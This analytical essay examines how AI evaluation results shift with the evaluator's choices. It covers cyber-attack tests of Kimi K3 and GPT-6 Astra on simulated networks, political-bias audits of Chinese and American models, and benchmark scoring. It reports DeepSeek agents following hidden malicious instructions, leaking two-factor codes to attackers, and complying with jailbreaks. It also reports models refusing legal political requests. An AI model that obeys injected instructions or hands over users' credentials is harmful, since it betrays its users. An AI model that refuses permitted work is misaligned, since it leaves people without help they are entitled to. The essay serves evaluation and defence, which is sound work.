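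An attacker's tools can greatly change the result. In an early test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result was accurate for an attacker with poor tools, but treating it as the model's limit would have meant underestimating any attacker willing to write better software.

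Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. Much of what a leading intelligence service can do is classified, so an outside evaluator can't check whether its own team is good enough. UK AISI partly addresses this by designing its practice networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency. The NCSC knows a lot about British methods and the attacks it has detected, though presumably less about methods that rivals have kept hidden.

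A test that gives evaluators every advantage will overstate the danger posed by an ordinary customer. Such tests are still worth running, but evaluators should test the model both with and without safeguards and publish both results. The difference between the results measures how much protection would be lost if someone stole the weights.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the evaluation ends. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI describes the growing cyber capabilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An open-weight model's score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what attackers could get it to do.

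Some attackers have an intermediate kind of access because they use a model through a reseller. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller's customer still faces the model's refusals, but the model's provider sees only the reseller's account, so it is harder to single out a dangerous customer for stricter treatment.

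### Kimi K3 on a weakly defended network

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 combined differences in access with a particular target (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the first part, evaluators had the model attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best publicly released one had finished in seven attempts out of ten.

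As TechInformed points out, the steps aren't equal units of work. The later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of 17 steps doesn't mean that it did 60% as much as the US models. One success in ten is also an imprecise measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The second part tested whether the models could turn known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable US models averaged 20. K3 scored 32% overall because of its partial progress, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in June.

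UK AISI and CAISI made several choices that affect who the attacker in these tests is:

- They gave the models initial access to the simulated network, so the test says nothing about whether a model could break in from outside.
- Nobody was defending the network, and a model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.
- They had planted a route through the network deliberately.
- They turned off the system-level safeguards on the US models, which are on in the public versions. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

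The last choice makes sense for measuring the most each model can do, but it means the two averages apply to attackers with different access. The result for the US models applies to a thief, an insider or a government with special access. The result for K3 applies to anyone who can run the model, since Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes far more hardware than a hobbyist is likely to own, though a criminal gang could rent enough.

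For a stakeholder worried about theft by a foreign intelligence service, the US models are more dangerous, as their scores suggest. A stakeholder worried about ordinary criminals would have to compare K3's 17 steps with how many steps the US models would complete for a customer who kept running into refusals, and the joint assessment doesn't report that number.

Access may also help explain why K3 did so badly on exploits. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as a US official has alleged, those outputs would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block it. This is plausible but unproven. If so, safeguards on a public service can slow a rival developer as well as a criminal. The benefit didn't last long, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark a month later.

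The gap between open and closed models is narrowing. In an analysis before the K3 test, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. When UK AISI tested models on The Last Ones in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best, averaging 22 steps and completing the attack in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16 steps. By July, an open-weight model was doing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had in April.

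### Zero Energy, a harder network

By then, The Last Ones had become too easy for the most capable models. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. UK AISI had given it stronger security controls and had not deliberately built an attack route into it. A companion summary, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network's designers had carried out threat modelling and a security review, as a careful company would for its own systems.

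| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defences built into the network | Weak | Stronger controls, after a security review |
| Route through the network | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Starting position | Initial access | More access than intended, through a setup error |
| Open-weight model tested | Kimi K3 finished 1 attempt in 10 | None |
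| Best result | 7 of 10 attempts, as of July 2026 | 12 of 12 attempts |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker who can spend another $168 to try again.

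The setup error gave the models a head start, so UK AISI can't be sure they would have succeeded from the intended position. If Sol had the same head start, its failures are evidence that the error alone didn't make the network easy. UK AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results apply to an attacker who has already bypassed them. A member of the public who wanted to use Astra to attack a company would first have to get past the model's refusals.

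The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware instead of simulated networks, and the model had to find flaws that nobody had reported. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but in none at the top level, "Elite". Sol's success rates were between 14% and 17% on the first three levels, and it also failed every Elite challenge. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the levels evidently don't rank difficulty for a model as they do for a person. But because Astra failed every Elite challenge, 12 out of 12 isn't proof that it can break into anything.

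### How defenders change the comparison between models

None of the simulated networks had anyone watching, and this omission affects weaker models most. Suppose that an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the defenders notice a failed one and shut the attacker out. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that defenders notice a failure. An attempt succeeds with probability p, ends in detection with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that success comes first is therefore:

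p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Here p is the success rate on The Last Ones, which is 10% for K3 and 70% for the best closed model. The two detection rates are invented.

| | Defenders notice 1% of failures | Defenders notice 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (p = 10%) | 92% | 18% |
| Best closed model in July (p = 70%) | 99.6% | 82% |

On a network that is barely monitored, the two models are almost equally dangerous, because the weaker one can fail nine times without consequences. On a well-monitored network, the stronger model is more than four times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who reported only that K3 is "significantly below" the frontier would be right about the well-monitored network but would understate the danger to the barely monitored one.

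The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can make any number of them. It also uses success rates from a weak network for both columns, although a network with good monitoring probably has better defences too. More realistic figures would lower the attacker's chances in the right-hand column, particularly for K3.

### What the results mean for a bank

A large bank's network should resemble Zero Energy more than The Last Ones, and the bank has a security team, so K3's result is only a modest worry for the bank's own systems. Its smaller suppliers may be easier targets. The Zero Energy result is more serious because the models found routes the designers had not put there, so the bank can no longer assume that a careful design review has found every route an attacker could use.

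How urgent this is depends on who could use a model like Astra without its safeguards. At present, that includes OpenAI, the evaluators it gives access to, anyone who steals the weights, and anyone with a reliable jailbreak. The bank could reasonably consider this group small today and expect it to grow when open-weight models catch up.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the runs included no defenders. A security team might have caught Astra within minutes or not until morning. An attack that started at 7 p.m. and matched the fastest run would finish at about 12:20 a.m., before a team working office hours returned. The bank can test this by having authorised testers run a model against a copy of its network while its staff are on duty, and measuring how long the staff take to notice.

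Defensive AI could shorten that time, but banks may not be able to rely on it yet. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. One plausible reason is that a bank's agent could wrongly shut down a payment system, causing the damage it was meant to prevent, whereas an attacker whose agent crashes a machine loses just an opportunity.

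### What they mean for a small hospital

A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff at night is probably closer to The Last Ones, so it should worry more about K3's single success than about Astra's twelve. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, given initial access and an instruction to do so. Anyone with enough hardware can run K3 without a company refusing or reporting the request.

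A 10% success rate gives hospitals little protection when the attacker doesn't care which one pays the ransom. A gang with access to 100 similar hospitals could expect to break into about ten by trying each once. For a hospital, the number of attacks may matter more than the skill of each. The NCSC has found much the same in real incidents. Martin reported in late November that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved was new. The tools gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. An uplift trial that measures only whether one attack succeeds would miss most of these advantages.

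The hospital's best chance to stop an attack is during the initial break-in, which the tests skipped. Every attempt on The Last Ones began with the attacker already inside the network, so neither result is evidence that a model could have got in. When AI models reached real systems during security tests over the summer, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Changing those passwords and removing unnecessary systems from the internet would cost a hospital relatively little.

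Other official advice is harder for a hospital to follow. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner during the working day, and may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve the update. It would therefore gain more from moving such machines onto a separate network, where an intruder with a stolen office password can't reach them.

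### What they mean for a state

A government has to protect hospitals and banks as well as its own systems, so it can't choose one of these attackers and ignore the other. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Zero Energy is only indirect evidence about that danger, because it simulates an office network, not the equipment that runs a power station. But attackers often reach such equipment through the office network, and a government would be unwise to rely only on the defences between the two.

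An intelligence service that can already break into a network like Zero Energy doesn't need AI to succeed, but it gains a great deal if a $168 run replaces weeks of work by scarce specialists, who can then turn to harder targets. Barnett and Thiergart expected skilled attackers to ignore AI systems that were no better than people, unless the systems saved enough money or made attacks possible on a new scale. The December result suggests that this exception now applies to some networks. Evaluators who want to measure uplift for a state should therefore count the hours of expert work saved as well as the successful attacks.

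The two results also call for different policies. No government can recall K3, so the only defence against it is to strengthen the networks it might attack. With Astra, a government can still try to keep the weights out of a rival's hands. If a rival stole them, its attackers would have the version without safeguards that UK AISI tested. So it matters a great deal to a state that OpenAI hasn't specified which thieves its security should stop.

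## Does the result change when another country writes the political questions?

To test for political bias, someone has to decide what a good answer to a disputed question looks like, and officials in Washington, Tallinn and Beijing would decide differently. Hacking tests usually avoid this problem because the attack either works or it doesn't. Researchers in several countries have now written their own political questions. They agree that Chinese models often repeat their government's positions, but disagree about how often, on which subjects, and whether American models have a similar problem.

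### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

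The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in tests of one kind of hijacking, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

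These security results don't depend much on the evaluator's politics, because an agent that gives away its user's login codes has failed that user in any country. But the results describe one company's models in 2025. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 public hijacking attacks ever succeeded against this Chinese model. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

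### How CAISI scored the political answers

For the political part, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI probably drew on earlier work with the State Department. A July 2025 Reuters report in The Standard, *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, described a joint effort by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials asked Chinese and American models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether a model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points.

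A State Department official told Reuters that the department might eventually publish the results to raise the alarm about ideologically slanted AI. Someone with that aim has a reason to choose questions on which Chinese models do badly. The results may still be correct, but this motive makes tests by other people more valuable.

CAISI attached "narrative flags" to its questions. These appear to be party claims that a grader looks for in each answer. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did. The absolute rates are lower than that ratio may suggest. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 went along with 5% of the misleading talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. That is about twice the American rate in English and at least four times the rate in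 Chinese.

CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers align with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, but very little in Spanish or Arabic, so a tester who used only one of those two languages would have found little sign of the problem.

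NIST warns that the 26% score for Moonshot's Kimi is not directly comparable with the 12% for V3.1. CAISI had added questions and flags since the DeepSeek report. Suppose an answer repeats two of the ten claims that graders look for, and so scores 20%. If the evaluators add five more claims and the same answer contains four of them, its score rises to 40%. Comparisons within the later test are sound, because CAISI put the same questions to each model. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

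### Tests written in Europe

Estonia borders Russia and left a Chinese-led diplomatic group of Central and Eastern European countries, and its intelligence service asked DeepSeek about Russia and China. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* reports that DeepSeek usually declined to discuss a Chinese ambassador's remark that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. When the service asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described friendly relations and mentioned no criticism. About 80% of its answer to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of Chinese talking points, although the question did not mention China.

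An American evaluator probably wouldn't have asked most of these questions. But the Estonian service gives examples instead of rates and doesn't name the Western systems it says did better.

The Estonian report inspired a larger experiment at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, on subjects from food to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced the country in the question. Of the 5,760 English answers about the 36 countries, 551 (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3.

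The subject of the question mattered much more than the country. When the researcher asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, it gave one sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers scoring at least 2 rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Z.ai's GLM-5 rose from 8% to 62%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14%. Taiwan was an exception, since even a question about its food could produce a statement that the island belongs to China.

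The Estonian service concludes that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West. The CEIAS results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that Chinese developers train their models to satisfy regulators at home, and that this training also affects the models' answers about other countries. Kimi's answer about Australia would be poor propaganda, because an Australian reader would notice the change of subject. The answers may harm readers under either explanation.

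*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) is an EU-funded audit mainly concerned with Russia. It put seven questions about Russian claims to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin language in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). One different answer would have changed that rate to 14% or 43%.

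The Estonian service and Samokhodskyi both asked DeepSeek about Bucha, where Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians in 2022, and formed different impressions of it. The Estonian service asked whether Russia had committed crimes there, and DeepSeek responded that it could not answer. Samokhodskyi asked whether Ukraine had staged the massacre. A model can correctly reject that claim without accusing Russia of anything, so the second question is easier for a model trained to avoid offending the Russian government. The two evaluators may also have used different versions of DeepSeek.

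Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, funded *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues. They tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese "information guidance". They worried that Europeans might unknowingly use a Chinese model inside another company's product, so they looked beyond slogans for "soft propaganda", such as an ordinary-looking answer that leaves out the bad news.

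To find out what the models had learned to say, Colville and colleagues began a model's reasoning with a statement that it needed to remember what its fine-tuning had taught it about China, then let it continue. Qwen3 produced rules about staying positive and avoiding critical statements. Some of these rules might be made up, because the opening presupposes that such rules exist. But CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that Qwen's instructions for the United States, Kenya and Belgium were to remain "neutral and objective". This contrast makes it more likely that the rules about China reflect the model's training.

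| Evaluator | Main worry | What counted against a model | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A rival's influence and weak security | Repeating misleading party narratives | 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1 |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | Estonia's security, and Russia | Omissions and Chinese talking points | Examples only |
| CEIAS | Distorted answers about other countries | Material about China displacing the country in the question | 35% in English and 75% in Mandarin on the ten most sensitive topics |
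| Samokhodskyi | Russian claims about the war | Endorsing propaganda, or balancing it against facts | 29% in Russian |
| Colville and colleagues | Chinese models hidden in European products | Slogans, omissions and selective wording | Closest of the models tested to the official line |

All five evaluators come from, or received money from, countries wary of China or Russia. Their agreement is still useful, because they chose different questions and scoring methods. But an Indonesian or Brazilian evaluator might have had other priorities, and a Chinese regulator would reverse some of the verdicts. For example, the American officials counted support for China's claims in the South China Sea against a model, but a company releasing a chatbot in China would want the model to support those claims.

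### Errors, refusals and opinions

A model can state something false, decline to answer, or take a side in a dispute that evidence can't settle. Evaluators often count all three as "censorship" or "propaganda", although they harm the user in different ways.

If a model denies that China detained Uyghurs in camps, testers in any country can check the claim against documents and witnesses. A refusal leaves users uninformed but doesn't mislead them, and they can look elsewhere. CEIAS cites a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* in which Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, and Western models refused no more than 3%. Ownership of the islands in the South China Sea, by contrast, is disputed. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over the waters but did not decide who owns the islands. A model that presents either China's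 or the Philippines' ownership as settled takes a side.

Combining refusals and false answers in one score can change which model looks worse. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60% of the time. Suppose one model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers two falsely, while another answers all 100 and gets ten wrong. The first model looks worse on a measure like NewsGuard's, with 42 failures against ten, but would probably look better on a measure like CAISI's, because a refusal repeats no talking points. NIST nevertheless describes CAISI's scores as rates of censorship. The scoring method in the State and Commerce Departments' memo is clearer because it records separately whether a model engaged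 with the question.

Evaluators also disagree about balanced answers. Colville and colleagues asked DeepSeek whether Xi Jinping is a good president. DeepSeek's answer was that some people may appreciate Xi's leadership and that others might criticise measures on civil liberties because of their own values. The researchers classed this as soft propaganda because it presents criticism as a matter of personal taste. A similarly structured answer about an American president might satisfy the White House's demand for ideological neutrality.

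Samokhodskyi argues that American models have a similar fault. They got 86% to 95% of the answers right and never endorsed propaganda outright, but in 5% to 19% of cases they presented clear facts as a matter of perspective. One model's answer was that who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi is right that a model shouldn't treat Russia's invasion as a matter of opinion. But the question was who "provoked" the conflict, which invites an account of its causes as well as a judgement of guilt. Asking who invaded whom would have better tested whether the model would state the fact.

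*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids writing an answer key by measuring how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, though this can't establish which answer is true. It used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that DeepSeek-R1 differed significantly from the comparison models. Most of those were Western, and the researchers accept that Eastern ones could have given a different result. If most of the comparison models were Chinese, an American model might stand out instead.

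### American models and American positions

No published study seems to have systematically measured how often American models repeat Washington's official positions. The closest comparisons tend to look for bias in one direction. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers turned Chinese-language news articles into general questions without names, dates or places, and asked both models these questions in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and "anti-US sentiment".

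This scheme measures sentiment rather than error, so it might count a model as biased for accurately describing civilian deaths in an American airstrike, but would not for wrongly denying them. The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by also measuring pro-American and anti-Chinese sentiment, checking accuracy separately, and using judges from several countries.

*How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?*, published in July 2026 by Russia Matters, a Harvard project, came closer to comparing each model with its home country's interests. Researchers put nine questions to Claude, Alice, DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Ukraine's Lapathoniia. Alice initially declined to say who had started the war, while the other four named Russia or Vladimir Putin. All five called it a war instead of using the Kremlin's term, "special military operation".

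When asked which countries benefit from the war, each of the five models left out its own country. Claude named China, India and arms manufacturers worldwide, but not the United States, which DeepSeek, Alice and Lapathoniia named. DeepSeek left out China, which Claude, Alice and Mistral named. Russia Matters criticised DeepSeek's omission as following the party line but did not comment on Claude's. One question asked once is weak evidence of home bias, and France and Ukraine are less obvious answers than the United States or China. Still, the published answers suggest that the evaluators were more alert to bias in a Chinese model than in an American one.

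They made a similar mistake on the question of who is responsible for the war's continuation. Mistral's published answer divides responsibility between Russia, Ukraine and Western countries that send military aid, but the summary says that Mistral pointed to Russia. DeepSeek gave much the same answer, and the summary criticizes it. Evaluators could reduce the risk of such mistakes by grading answers without knowing which model wrote them.

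Ukrainian researchers have tested American models for a different bias, prejudice against Ukraine. *What does AI think about Ukraine?* covers 27 open models, including ones from Microsoft, Google and Meta, on ten themes such as history, religion and anti-corruption policy. Such a test could show whether an American model is unfair to Ukraine, but not whether it is too generous to the United States.

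An evaluator could build the reverse of CAISI's test from claims that American officials have made and that independent evidence contradicts. Old claims would be too easy, because models have been trained on years of American reporting that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003. Recent claims would be a better test, although they are harder to check. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, reported that Samokhodskyi made a similar suggestion to Euronews and asked who tracks how AI systems answer questions about Greenland or Venezuela. A tester could also use CEIAS's method, asking American models for 36 countries' policies on Taiwan or sanctions and counting how often they give Washington's policy instead of the country's own.

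### State messages in American models

The American models in CAISI's test went along with a few misleading party narratives, although no Chinese regulator had approved these models. A study in *Nature*, reported in Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026), offers one explanation. The researchers found state-coordinated media among more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset that developers use for training. Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

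The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

The researchers couldn't retrain the closed commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, and they come from old models.

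The pattern extended beyond China. In a test with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, the countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions in their main language than in English. The comparison used English as the baseline, so it can't detect a slant in the English answers. American media are not under state control, but a model trained on a lot of American text could still absorb American assumptions.

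Osmonbekov also reported a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board asked ten models from six companies for political criticism of leaders in different countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country.

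Claude Sonnet 4 was readier to criticise the American president than the Chinese one, which is evidence against a simple bias towards the home government. But it could still fail a Chinese dissident in Sydney. The board ran its tests from Australia, where flyers criticising leaders are legal, yet Llama 4 Maverick justified one refusal by saying that such criticism could be illegal in China. An evaluator who looked only for false statements would have missed this, because a refusal can be accurate about Chinese law and still deny help to someone the law doesn't cover.

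American models can also pass on Russian state messages. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, as well as DeepSeek, cited Russian state media in answers about Ukraine. A count of such citations isn't comparable with Samokhodskyi's rates of endorsed propaganda, because a good answer may quote the Kremlin to correct it.

### The same model on different websites

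CAISI and CEIAS found that language made a large difference to most Chinese models, but *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Its testers used over 100 prompts on about 30 topics.

Part of the explanation may be where each model was running. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models on its own machines. CEIAS used OpenRouter, which sends requests to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions. Colville and colleagues point out that a developer's website or app adds another layer of control, which could apply in every language. This layer doesn't always make a model stricter. Kimi K2 Thinking answered sensitive questions in full on Moonshot's site but followed the official line more closely elsewhere.

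Results also depend on the model's version and host. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by then, while Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in R1-Zero. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not show the political difference found in the other version. A newsroom should therefore test the exact version and host it plans to use, and ask each question several times.

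Developers can also change a model's politics. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested whether it had inherited DeepSeek's censorship. The researchers used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and had AI models from four American companies judge the answers. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed, while the new model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

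Colville and colleagues, by contrast, found that no attempt to retrain or "de-censor" a Chinese model had entirely removed its information guidance. The two results are compatible because the developers in that study modified the Chinese models themselves, while CTGT trained a separate model on selected outputs for financial work. CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells customised models to companies, though it says those don't use Chinese models. Its result is a good reason to test a model built from a Chinese one before rejecting it, but a buyer can't assume every such model will be free of censorship.

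### Code written for a Tibetan customer

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 avoids many arguments about viewpoint, because evaluators can check code for security flaws without agreeing on the status of Tibet. According to CEIAS, R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time. If politically sensitive prompts raise that rate by 50%, the largest increase reported, a Tibetan customer would get insecure code about 28% of the time. About two-thirds of the flaws in that code would then have appeared for any customer, so checking all of R1's code would be more useful than checking only the code it writes for customers Beijing dislikes.

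A test with 30 programs for each customer would usually miss a difference of this size, because chance could explain the result. An evaluator would need about 310 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 28.5%.

The choice of customers can still reflect the evaluator's fears. CrowdStrike, an American company, looked for bias against Beijing's critics. An Iranian or Venezuelan evaluator might instead ask American models to write code for organisations in countries under US sanctions. The grading would be the same, and about 310 programs per customer would be enough to detect an effect as large as R1's.

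## Does the verdict change when the benchmarks or the user's priorities change?

Testers can agree on every right answer and still disagree about which model is better, because they have to choose the tests and decide how much each one counts. This happened in spring 2026 with V4 Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models about two months old, but on the tests CAISI chose, it did only about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

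### How far behind was V4 Pro?

DeepSeek claimed less than its test results might suggest. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two more answers. On short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In the simulated company network called The Last Ones, V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model at hacking even when it was new.

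| Basis of the comparison | Closest American model | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI read them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

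All five could be right, because they concern different tasks. A short hacking task needs one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, while the network requires a long series of steps. V4 Pro may have lacked the hacking skill for the later steps or the ability to keep to a long plan, and UK AISI warns that it can't tell from its results which was the problem.

### How CAISI turns test results into one number

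CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from research on school exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for rating chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

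OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. With a gap of 460 points, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). CAISI gives each score a margin of error of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds.

Users would barely notice that gap on easy tasks, but it would be obvious on hard ones. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time.

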